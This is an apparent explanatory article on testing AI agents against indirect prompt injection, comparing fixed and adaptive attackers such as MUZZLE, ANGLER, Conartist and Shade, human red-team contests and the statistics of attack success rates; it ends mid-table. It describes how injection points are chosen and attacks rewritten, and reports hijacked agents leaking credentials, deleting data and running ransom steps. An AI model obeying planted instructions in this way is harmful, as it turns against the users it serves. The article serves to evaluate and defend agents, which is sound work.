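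A proxy removes many signs of a test because the site and most of its content are real. But to alter an encrypted page, the proxy has to substitute its own security certificate, and Mythos 5 treated unfamiliar certificates as a sign of a simulation even when they were genuine. An agent might notice the substitution if it can inspect its network connection, but not if it sees only screenshots or page text. On a self-hosted copy, the tester can use believable company names and addresses without endangering a real company with the same ones, as long as the network is actually closed.

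## Why must the attacks adapt to the agent under test?

Testers fix a static attack set before the test and use it unchanged on every agent. An adaptive attacker is a person or program that changes the attack in response to what the agent does. In CAISI's experiment of January 2025, attacks developed specifically for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (since retired by Anthropic) raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. The model was the same in both measurements, so the 11% reflected the weakness of the old attacks more than the agent's resistance to hijacking.

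### Why CAISI tried the attacks on fresh tasks

CAISI's red-teamers developed the new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace and tested them on the rest. Without this split, luck could have produced part of the rise. Suppose testers try 100 wordings on the same 20 tasks, and each wording really works 20% of the time. If the results are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one wording will succeed on eight or more tasks. Testers who reported that score would overstate the wording's success rate as at least 40%, when it would work on only about 20% of new tasks.

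An attack's wording can also fit its original tasks too closely, for instance by mentioning a meeting that appears in only one of them. Held-out tasks expose this too. But the held-out tasks came from the same workspace, so CAISI also ran the new attacks in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking environments. The attacks worked there as well, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about the agent's environment.

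### Programs that revise their own attacks

Red-teaming by hand takes skilled people and must be repeated for each new model. Syros and colleagues automated it for web-browsing agents with a program called MUZZLE, which takes a user task, login details and a list of the attacker's goals, such as deleting a code repository. MUZZLE runs the agent on the ordinary task and records what the harness sends to the model. It then uses this record to rank the page elements the agent read. An element ranks higher if the agent is likely to notice it, an ordinary user could write there, and it has room for enough text. MUZZLE also has the agent pursue each of the attacker's goals openly, to learn which steps the site requires.

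Next, MUZZLE puts a placeholder in the highest-ranked element and repeats the user's task to see where the placeholder appears in the model's input. It tests different wordings at that point on the model alone, and starts a full browser run only when one seems to divert the model. If the full run fails, another language model diagnoses the failure. If the injected text was cut short or never reached the agent, MUZZLE moves to the next element. If the agent read the text but ignored it, MUZZLE rewrites the text.

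Syros and colleagues ran five searches for each of 20 combinations of agent and goal, and 44 of the 100 searches succeeded. They report these as 44 distinct attacks on a code-hosting site, a forum, a classified ads site and a database tool, but some are repeated successes on the same goal.

Choosing injection points based on the agent's behaviour was useful. Attacks in comments and replies worked best on all three sites where strangers can post. On the forum, attacks in new posts mostly failed because other posts pushed them out of view before the agent arrived. A tester who had chosen new posts in advance would have recorded failures for attacks the agent never read.

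A fixed set of attacks could easily miss some of the kinds that succeeded. GPT-4o hesitated when an injection told it directly to reveal the user's login details, but in four of five searches MUZZLE got it to type them into a fake login page. Three attacks crossed from one site to another. In two of them, a reply to a classified ad led the agent to log in to the database tool with stored credentials and delete a table of orders.

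Syros and colleagues also compared MUZZLE's attacks with WASP's fixed templates, running each 10 times on three sites. MUZZLE's attacks succeeded in 86.7% of runs and WASP's in 20%. The comparison is biased towards MUZZLE because the researchers chose goals for which they had already confirmed a working attack. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-VL and had no dedicated defences, so the rates are a poor guide to current products.

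### ANGLER and equal budgets

Huang and colleagues made a fairer comparison on REEF, with eight agents, including some of the newest models. They gave an adaptive program, ANGLER, and a non-adaptive attacker the same user tasks and the same budget of 100 runs per site for each agent. The non-adaptive attacker picked at random from the attacks each site allowed.

ANGLER starts with a coverage stage, in which it runs every combination of task and attack type a set number of times, so that an early lucky success doesn't steer the whole search towards one kind of attack. ANGLER stores every run in a pool, along with the verifiers' results and how far the agent went.

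In the second stage, ANGLER picks a past attack as a seed and has a language model rewrite it. It favors successful attacks while the pool is small, then gives more weight to near misses, in which the attacker's change did not last. The model's instructions depend on where a web attack stalled. If the agent never saw the planted button or link, the model changes its position or timing. If the agent saw it but didn't click, the model changes its wording or appearance. If the agent clicked but went no further, the model changes the text on the next page.

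The rewriting produces several candidate attacks, and a bandit algorithm chooses which one to run. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines wants to play the one that pays best, but can learn the odds only by spending money on machines that may be worse. ANGLER estimates each candidate's chance of success from earlier attacks with similar features, and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. Before each run, it draws a random value for each candidate from the range the evidence makes plausible, then runs the candidate with the highest value. Candidates that resemble past successes tend to get high values. An unfamiliar candidate has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest value and is tried.

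For attacks on web pages, ANGLER multiplies the estimated chance that the agent clicks the planted button or link by the estimated chance that it then completes the attacker's goal. An attack with a 60% chance of a click and a 20% chance of completion after that scores 12%. One with chances of 30% and 50% scores 15%, so ANGLER would rank it higher even though it is half as likely to get a click.

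| Agent's model | ASR, random selection | ASR, ANGLER |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.4% | 41.2% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 31.7% | 37.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.1% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 8.0% | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 11.6% | 14.6% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| Average | 15.24% | 20.36% |

These attack success rates (ASR) include attacks that add text to the user's own request. ANGLER did better against all eight agents, which would be unlikely if adaptation made no difference. The average gain is 5.1 percentage points, but it falls to 3.6 without GPT-4o, the oldest model.

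Adaptation made little difference to how many user tasks the agent completed. The completion rate fell from 61.9% to 46.4% under random selection and to 44.4% under ANGLER, so most of the drop would have appeared in a test without adaptation.

For a single agent, the gain can be smaller than the variation between runs. Huang and colleagues ran the whole ANGLER evaluation three times with Qwen3-VL and got 14.6%, 12.1% and 11.0%. Their main results use the first figure, which is the highest, while the third is below the 11.6% from the single run of random selection. They also removed one component of ANGLER at a time and got rates between 10.3% and 12.0%, which they take as evidence that each component helps. That evidence is weak because the complete program scored 12.1% and 11.0% in its other two runs.

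These gains are much smaller than CAISI's, perhaps partly because ANGLER uses a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write its attacks and lets it change only certain features of them. A more capable attacker with fewer restrictions might achieve much larger gains.

### Attacks that unfold over several steps

An adaptive attacker can also change its approach while the agent is still working. *Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on computer-use agents. Its attack program first plants false information that seems relevant to the user's task, then presents the harmful action as a necessary part of that task. The program monitors the agent's responses and changes the next step if the agent becomes suspicious.

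The main test runs 576 scenarios on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use files, email, web pages and other tools. Each attacker had up to three attempts at each scenario, and the table gives the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded.

| Agent's model | Fixed, one step | Fixed, several steps | MUZZLE | Conartist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0% | 2.95% | 17.71% | 32.12% |
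| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 5.56% | 11.28% | 22.92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 5.21% | 7.12% | 21.35% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 2.08% | 5.56% | 17.19% |

A tester who used only the fixed one-step attacks would have seen none succeed in 2,304 scenarios across the four agents. Rong and colleagues had to adapt MUZZLE, which was built for web agents, so its scores here may understate its effectiveness.

Spotting something suspicious often didn't protect the agent. Of Conartist's 185 successes against Qwen3.5-Plus, 144 got past security checks that the agent had started itself. Sometimes the check caused the harm, as when an agent opened a planted link to find out whether it was genuine.

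On 24 RedTeamCUA scenarios involving a copy of Reddit, Conartist succeeded in 16 against Qwen3.5-Plus, while MUZZLE succeeded in nine. Conartist succeeded in four against Claude Sonnet 5.5. Rong and colleagues say that Anthropic's servers checked new screenshots for injections and stopped the agent when they found something suspicious. Under the fixed attacks, the Claude agent completed none of its users' tasks. Fixed attacks can therefore still be worth testing, since they may show how easily a stranger can stop an agent from working.

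The high success rates depend on feedback from the agent under attack. Rong and colleagues also reused attack strategies from earlier runs without this feedback. The strategies succeeded in 3.65% of cases when the goal of the user's task was changed, and in 2.78% when user tasks were assigned at random.

CAISI's attacks, by contrast, continued to work on unfamiliar tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that Conartist builds its false story around a particular task, so the story makes less sense when the user asks for something else. An outside attacker can practice on a private copy of the agent but usually can't watch other people's agents work. The 32% rate therefore overstates the danger from an attacker who has to guess the task, while the rates near 3% may understate the danger from one who can predict it. A tester could report results for both kinds of attacker.

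### Attackers trained in advance

MUZZLE and Conartist use general-purpose models to write their attacks. A tester can also train a model to attack. In reinforcement learning, the training program rewards the attacking model when its text hijacks the target, so the model learns to write text that works. Wen and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker called RL-Hammer this way and reported success rates of 98% against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to give planted instructions a lower priority than the user's. Newer models have since replaced both targets.

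The AI company Reflection tested its model Beam with both a fixed attack and a trained attacker (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). In every episode, the fixed attack placed the same kind of message, written as if from the user, in the output of a tool such as an email reader. Beam carried out the attacker's goal in 3.1% of 949 episodes in one set of environments and 3.6% of 560 in another. When Reflection added a short policy to the prompt telling Beam to ignore instructions in tool outputs, the rates fell to 0.3% and zero.

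For the adaptive test, the security company Gray Swan used Shade, an attacking program trained partly on techniques that had worked in the company's public competitions. Shade had up to 200 attempts at each of 85 scenarios taken from recorded agent runs. Individual injections rarely worked, but Reflection says a persistent search could still find a successful attack in most scenarios. The two tests used different tasks and agent software, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference. Reflection also warns that its near-zero rates apply to one fixed attack and don't measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to the model or the policy.

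Gray Swan trained Shade's injection attacker against Claude models, so Reflection advises caution when comparing the results across models. An attacker trained against one company's models may be better at finding their weaknesses than those of a competitor's models. If so, the same attacker, given the same number of attempts, could test one agent harder than another.

### Human crowds

People can invent attacks that no program has learned to write. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a three-week public competition that Gray Swan held with $40,000 in prizes. It covered 41 scenarios, in which agents called functions, wrote code or operated a computer through screenshots. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model.

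Each scenario began partway through an agent's work. Participants saw the conversation so far and the exact harmful action they had to make the agent take, then wrote text for a place an attacker might control, such as an email or an advertisement. In nearly every scenario, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5%. Both are now old models. In the main results, participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. In the computer-use scenarios, which are the closest to web browsing, 3.13% of attempts succeeded overall, but 16.2% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, whose models were tested, are among the paper's authors. Participants did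 not know which model they were attacking, because the website hid the names and gave each person a different set of labels.

These percentages depend heavily on what participants chose to try. Participants could move freely between models and scenarios, and every trial message counted as an attempt, even if they never submitted it for judging. The researchers removed exact duplicates but kept reworded copies. Suppose one participant fails 19 times, succeeds once and moves on, for a success rate of 5%. Another has the same results but, before moving on, tries 20 slightly reworded copies of the successful attack, all of which work. The second participant's rate is 21 out of 40, or 52.5%, although both have found the same weakness.

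In the competition, the largest group of near-identical attacks contained 63 successes across 21 scenarios and nine models, all from one person. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence. But they also report that between 130 and 160 people attacked most models, and that the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate. They found that the order of the models stayed largely stable throughout, so the ranking is better supported than the success rates.

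The agents could be more vulnerable in a single turn than the rates Dziemian and colleagues report. They call these rates an upper bound because real attackers rarely know as much about the conversation as the participants did. That information helped the participants, but their failed experiments lowered the rates, and a more skilled attacker with the same information could do better.

### Attacks from strong models work on weaker ones

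After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked between 25% and 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

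Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit a more basic weakness to beat a resistant model, and that other models share this weakness. A simpler trick may work only on models that are easy to fool. Some attacks may instead have worked on several models because participants could see what worked on one and adapt it for the next. Still, TRAP's injections also transferred from the most resistant model to the others.

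This pattern makes static sets misleading for the strongest agents. If testers collect attacks by trying them on a cheap, weak model, they may learn a lot about other weak models from the collection but almost nothing about a strong one. The competition's public release is an extreme case. For safety reasons, the researchers kept most attacks private and published 95 that had beaten Qwen's model but had not transferred to any closed-source model. Those 95 should therefore have a success rate near zero on the same closed-source models.

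CAISI, which helped analyse the competition, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that contests are particularly useful once models can resist known static attacks. Attacks from a contest also become outdated, so Gray Swan repeats the contest with new scenarios and newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026.

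It also describes a three-week bug bounty in 2026, in which participants attack production agents, including the software around the model. This should be a better test of how well the finished products resist attack than a contest in which participants attack a model partway through a prepared conversation. Reflection, which helps sponsor the bounty, calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far, but gives no results.

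### The price of adaptation

Time is a bigger obstacle to adaptive testing than money. Rong and colleagues spent about $0.12 per scenario when attacking GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, or roughly $70 for all 576. Scenarios that required operating a desktop cost more, up to $4.42 each, and took 52 minutes on average. ANGLER's 900 runs per agent would take 16 to 75 hours if done one after another, depending on the model.

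A bigger problem is that adaptive results are harder to repeat. A second laboratory can send an agent exactly the same text from a static set, but an adaptive attacker may take a different path each time, as ANGLER's three results for Qwen3-VL show. Even when Dziemian and colleagues reran fixed attacks that had already succeeded, many failed against the same models.

Testers also cannot compare two agents simply because both faced an adaptive attacker, since the same attacker's effectiveness can vary widely between studies. MUZZLE succeeded in 86.7% of runs in its developers' comparison with WASP, but in no more than 17.71% of scenarios for any agent in Rong and colleagues' main test. The two studies used different agents, tasks and numbers of attempts.

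A fair comparison requires the same attack budget for both agents. The attacker should get the same number of attempts, use the same model, start with the same knowledge, and see the same kind of feedback. Huang and colleagues also choose the user tasks independently of earlier results, so ANGLER can't use all its runs on whichever tasks are easiest. With human attackers, testers would need to match hours and skill, which is much harder.

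An adaptive attacker can also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. Rong and colleagues tested StepJack, which breaks an attack into harmless-looking steps, and found that it failed to produce a usable attack in about 29% to 35% of cases. Testers should report these failures separately, because they look like successful resistance in the final score. They should also first try the attacker on an agent they know is vulnerable. If it fails there too, a low score on the new agent is little evidence that the agent can resist attacks.

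### Two tests for two decisions

Developers can keep the advantages of both methods by using them for different purposes. A static set is well suited to regression testing, in which developers repeat the same checks after every change to make sure nothing has broken. If an attack that used to fail starts working after an update, they have a specific problem to investigate and can rerun the attack after fixing it. They should still repeat each attack several times.

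Passing that test is not a good reason to release the agent, because developers may have tuned it to the attacks in the set. In BrowseSafe++, the fixed attacks made GPT-5.5 look safer than Sonnet 5, but an adaptive search reversed the order. A release decision should therefore rest on an adaptive test of the whole product, with its safeguards on and a search budget set before the developers see any results. They should run the search more than once and publish the range of results, because the result of any single search depends partly on luck.

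Testers can then add successful attacks from the adaptive test to the static set, to catch any later update that brings back the same weakness. They also need to update the attacker. Suppose attacks succeeded 10% of the time against last year's version of an agent and 20% of the time against this year's, but the testers also improved their attacker. They can't tell whether the agent has become weaker until they run last year's agent against this year's attacker.

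## How many attempts are enough, and what does a score of zero show?

Running each attack once and running it 200 times can produce very different attack success rates for the same agent. Both rates can be useful, since some attackers get one chance and others get thousands. But testers can't reliably calculate the second rate from the first, even with the simple formula that seems to allow it.

### From one attempt to many

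Let *p* be the chance that an attack succeeds on one attempt. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works 2% of the time has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 64% chance in 50.

The same formula gives the number of attempts a tester needs to find a weakness. For a 95% chance of at least one success, *k* has to be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), which is 29 attempts if the attack works 10% of the time and 299 if it works 1% of the time. A tester who stops after 10 attempts will miss the 1% weakness about nine times out of ten.

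An attacker can spread attempts across many people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 points out that one piece of text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it. Suppose 1,000 members of the hobby forum ask their agents to summarise the thread about bicycle lamps, and the stranger's comment works 0.2% of the time. On average, the comment will switch two members' displays to dark, whether or not the attempts are independent.

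The right number of attempts for a test therefore depends on the threat model. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually can't make many attempts, because they don't know the details of the agent and each attempt raises the risk of detection. This argument is good for an attacker who repeatedly emails one victim, but weaker for one who posts a comment that thousands of agents will read before a moderator notices it.

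### Why the formula overshoots

Real results can depart far from the formula, as they did in Gray Swan's November 2025 tests of Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark used attacks from a public competition, selected because they had worked on several models. According to the news site The Decoder, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with 10 and 63% with 100. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model has one chart for indirect prompt injection and another that adds direct attacks by the user. The Decoder doesn't specify which chart its figures come from.

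If every case had the same 4.7% chance of failing on each attempt, the formula would predict 38.2% after 10 attempts and 99.2% after 100. The first prediction is slightly too high and the second far too high. The simplest explanation is that some cases are more likely to fail than others. The table compares the measured rates with three imaginary benchmarks, all with the same average on one attempt.

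| Attempts | Measured | All cases fail 4.7% of the time | Half fail 9.4% of the time, half never | 63% fail 7.46% of the time, 37% never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 31.4% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 50.0% | 63.0% |

If half the cases never fail, the rate can't rise above 50%, however many attempts the attacker makes. Assuming instead that 37% never fail reproduces the measured figures almost exactly. But those cases may fail rarely rather than never. If they failed once in 10,000 attempts on average, the overall rate would still be about 63% after 100 attempts, but it would reach 86% after 10,000. Testers who stop at 100 attempts can't tell whether the remaining cases fail rarely or never, so they shouldn't extend the curve beyond the attempts they made.

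A set of cases that vary in difficulty produces fewer broken cases than a uniform set with the same average success rate, because extra attempts are wasted on cases the attacker has already broken. Applying the formula to the average rate therefore gives the highest possible figure, provided that attempts on each case are independent and equally good. Attempts that are variations on one trick tend to fail together, which lowers the figure further. An adaptive attacker can raise it, because the hundredth attempt may be much better than the first.

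### CAISI's five tasks

CAISI measured the effect of repetition by repeating the attacks for its five malicious tasks on an agent using the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Besides the harmless email and the malicious program, the third task was to send a stranger a two-factor authentication code, the one-time code that confirms a login. The fourth was to find everyone the user was meeting that day and send each of them a phishing email with their name in it. The fifth was a complete ransom attack, in which the agent had to email the user's five largest files to the attacker, delete the originals and the sent message, and then send the user a demand for money.

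When CAISI made 25 attempts at each attack, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had the same 57% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the rate would have risen to practically 100%. CAISI's two averages could arise if attacks never succeeded in a fifth of the cases and succeeded about 71% of the time in the rest. Most of the successes would then come within two or three attempts, and further attempts would add very little.

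Rates for individual tasks ranged from far below the 57% average to well above it, and they changed significantly with repetition. A single attempt can make an elaborate attack look safer than it is. An agent that has accepted the ransom instructions may still fail at one of the deletions, and a second attempt gives it another chance to get every step right. The attacker needs only one complete run, whereas sending a stranger 25 harmless emails does little more damage than sending one.

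CAISI repeated a fixed attack, so its 25 attempts mainly measured how much the agent's behaviour varied. Gray Swan's 100 attempts drew on a collection of different attacks. Shade, Gray Swan's attacking program, revises its attacks as it goes. An attack success rate after 100 attempts therefore means something different in each case, even for the same agent.

### The figures for current models

Anthropic stopped reporting the ART benchmark in 2026 because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. It now reports an indirect prompt injection benchmark that Gray Swan built with Anthropic, CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and other developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools, and 1,130 attacks chosen because they transferred well between models. The attackers try to cause harm that can't be undone, such as leaking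 private data or making a payment.

Against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Anthropic gives 15-attempt rates of 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds 2.8% for Fable 5. Attackers succeeded 33.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 with 10 attempts, but the benchmark has since changed, so comparing these rates doesn't show how much Opus 5 has improved.

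The formula overshoots here too. It predicts 3.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. It predicts 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed 3.1% of the time on one attempt, but the measured rate was 20.0%.

The low average for Opus 5 could hide a serious weakness. If each of the 28 scenarios counts equally, one scenario that fails 5.6% of the time and 27 that never fail would produce averages of 0.2% on one attempt and 2.1% on 15, very close to the published figures. In the one weak scenario, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 58% of the time, so the average would understate the risk to a user whose work resembled that scenario. Other distributions of failures across the scenarios also fit, because Anthropic rounds the 0.2%.

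Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In October, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reported that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Most of its remaining weakness was in operating a computer through a graphical interface, which is how many web-browsing agents work.

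### Counting attempts and counting scenarios

Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 with Shade show that an average over attempts is an incomplete measure of safety. Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. With extended thinking on and safeguards off, 0.56% of the coding attempts and 0.54% of the computer-use attempts succeeded, so by this measure the agent was about equally safe in both settings.

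But the coding successes were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios, while the computer-use successes all came from one of the 14, where 15 of the 200 attempts (7.5%) worked. The computer-use result points to one specific fault that a developer can look for, whereas the coding result suggests a rarer weakness that appears in many kinds of work.

An attacker who can make 200 attempts cares about how many scenarios they can break. With the computer-use average of 0.54% per attempt, the formula predicts that this attacker would break 66% of scenarios, but the measured share was 7%.

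Small differences in the number of broken scenarios can also be noise. When Anthropic turned on probes that inspect incoming content for injections, the share of successful coding attempts against Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The increase was probably chance. It is hard to see how the probes could have helped the attacker, and a scenario that yields one success in 200 attempts could easily yield none the next time.

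### The upper bound on a clean result

An agent that resists every attack in a test may still have a true failure rate above zero, because an agent that rarely fails can pass a short test by chance. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that the agent resists all *n* attacks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester can use this formula to find the largest *p* for which a score of zero failures would still be plausible.

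The usual two-sided 95% confidence interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.025 and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*). A tester who only wants to claim that the rate is below some limit can use a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% at the upper end and so replaces 0.025 with 0.05. This bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

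| Clean independent trials | Two-sided 95% upper bound | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 23.2% | 19.3% |
| 129 | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| 140 | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.12% | 0.10% |

The row for 129 trials applies to Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5, in which no attack succeeded in any scenario with the strongest safeguards on. The Decoder's headline is based on this result. The result is also compatible with an attacker breaking about one similar scenario in 36, given the same 10 attempts at each. That rate would be much worse than zero for a product that people use millions of times a day.

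To claim with one-sided 95% confidence that attacks succeed less than 0.1% of the time, a developer needs 2,995 trials without a successful attack. If one attack succeeds, the requirement rises to roughly 4,700 trials. An agent with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a successful attack. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about 0.0035%. A developer who wants to show a very low rate therefore needs either a much larger test or an agent far safer than the claim.

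### Why 2,800 attempts may count as 14 trials

3,000 failed attacks on one scenario would show that this scenario is hard to break with those attacks, but almost nothing about other scenarios. All the attempts share the same page, user task and attacker's goal. If the attacks fail because the planted text sits below the part of the page the agent reads, all 3,000 will fail for that reason.

In the computer-use test with Shade, for example, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking and no safeguards had a 0.0% success rate, even after 200 attempts per scenario. The other 200-attempt percentages in the same table are all multiples of one fourteenth, so the test probably had 14 scenarios, as it did for Opus 5. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.13% if the 2,800 attempts are treated as independent, but 23.2% if each scenario is counted as one trial. The second bound is a better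 guide to how the agent would fare in a new scenario, because the test covered only 14.

Statisticians correct for cases between these extremes with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between attempts in the same scenario. Dividing the total number of attempts by the design effect gives a rough equivalent in independent attempts. For Opus 5 on computer use, *ρ* is about 0.07, so its 2,800 attempts were equivalent to about 190 independent ones. This estimate rests on one broken scenario and could be well off. A test with no successes can't be used to estimate *ρ*, so the cautious choice is to set it to 1 and count each scenario once.

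With 2,800 runs, a tester could try 14 scenarios 200 times each or 280 scenarios 10 times each. If no attack succeeded, the second design would lower the two-sided bound from 23.2% to 1.3%. But the 1.3% bound applies to an attacker with 10 attempts, while the 23.2% bound applies to one with 200. If an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts, 10 attempts will reveal the weakness 10% of the time and 200 attempts will reveal it 87% of the time. Many scenarios with few attempts suit a test of ordinary exposure, such as a comment that each agent reads once, but testing against a persistent attacker requires more attempts at each scenario. A tester could reasonably run the broad test first and then use the remaining attempts on the scenarios with the most serious consequences.

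### Attacks outside the set

A confidence bound extends a result from a sample to the population it came from, but testers rarely draw attacks at random. They write them, collect them from competitions or choose those that worked on other models. Even if the trials were independent, the bound would apply only to more attacks of the same kind, and a real attacker can use another kind.

In BrowseSafe++, the original injections succeeded against GPT-5.5 on five of 1,024 tasks, which gives a 95% interval of 0.16% to 1.14%. The adaptive search succeeded on 65% of the same tasks. The interval was correct, but only for one attempt with the original injections. Another 10,000 tasks would have narrowed it without moving it closer to 65%.

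A score of zero can also become outdated when the model or the attacker changes. Anthropic said Opus 4.5's zero on computer use had "fully saturated" the test, and promised to develop stronger attacks. VentureBeat reported from the system card for the next version, Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, that attackers using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200, without safeguards. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was still 57.1%. The new model may have been more vulnerable, the attacks may have been stronger, or both, but in any case the zero from November was a poor guide to the risk in February.

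In a coding environment, 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 also produced no successes. By July, Shade succeeded in 23 of 40 coding scenarios against Opus 4.8 with extended thinking. These are again different models, and Anthropic trains Shade's coding attacker on earlier models before testing new ones, so these results don't show what caused the rise.

### What to publish with a score

To interpret an attack success rate, a reader also needs the unit, the number of attempts, what the attacker had to work with, a confidence interval, and the results by task. Anthropic gives the first three for an earlier test of its Chrome extension, where the rate is the share of attacks encountered by the agent that succeeded, and an adaptive attacker has 100 attempts per environment. Each bar in the chart represents about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, according to Anthropic's post. A confidence interval calculated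 from those totals would be too narrow, for the same reason as with Shade's 2,800 attempts.

Opus 5's computer-use result could be published in full like this: with extended thinking on and safeguards off, 15 of 2,800 attack attempts succeeded, all in one of 14 scenarios. The attacker was an adaptive program optimised on these scenarios, and it made 200 attempts at each. If the 14 scenarios are a fair sample of the agent's work, the 95% confidence interval for the share of scenarios such an attacker can break is 0.2% to 33.9%.

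Most of this is in Anthropic's system card or follows from it, but the card doesn't give the attacker's goal in the one scenario that failed. A developer might accept a 7.5% chance per attempt that the agent sends a stranger a harmless email, at least until the next update. If the agent instead emailed the user's files and deleted the originals, the same chance would be a good reason to withhold that ability from the product.

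## How far can published scores be compared and carried over?

Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser agent since August 2025. With safeguards on, the successive figures are 11.2%, 1.4%, 0.5% and zero. They come from different tests, with different attacks and ways of counting, so they can't be read as one steady improvement. To judge whether a newer Claude is safer than an older one, or than a competitor's agent, a reader first has to work out which figures measure the same thing.

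### Anthropic's browser tests

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced a trial with 1,000 paying users and gave results for 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new mitigations and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer led Claude to delete the user's emails. Anthropic ran every test in autonomous mode, an experimental option in which Claude asked for approval less often.

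Two of the August figures are hard to interpret. The text gives 23.6% as the rate without mitigations, but a chart caption says this version had "only previous safety mitigations", so the figure may not measure the model alone. The 11.2% rate doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, since 13 out of 123 would be 10.6% and 14 would be 11.4%. Anthropic may have run each case several times or averaged across scenarios.

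In November 2025 Anthropic tested its models with an attacking program that combined known techniques, and counted only attacks that the model encountered. Opus 4.5 followed 8.0% of them without added safeguards, 7.6% with the safeguards from the browser extension's original launch, and 1.4% with improved ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%.

In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) cites attack success rates of 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6 and 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5, both from Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.6. He describes each as the share of scenarios in which at least one of many attempts succeeded, but doesn't say whether safeguards were on. Sonnet 4.5 could therefore have scored 13.8% in November and 49.36% a few months later without becoming any easier to attack.

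Anthropic tested Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, with attacks from professional red-teamers, making 10 attempts in each of 129 environments. VentureBeat reported success rates of 31.5% before safeguards and 0.5% after. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 also gives 31.5% for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, but 0.08% with them, which is one success in 1,290 attempts. The 0.08% figure is for auto mode, which checks incoming content and outgoing actions, so the change from 0.5% may reflect better safeguards. VentureBeat also writes that the attacker adapted in real time. Anthropic calls the evaluation adaptive, but describes environments that already contain the attacks.

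Opus 5 scored 3.70% without safeguards and zero in auto mode, as The Decoder correctly reported.

| Published | Model | Attacks | What the rate counts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
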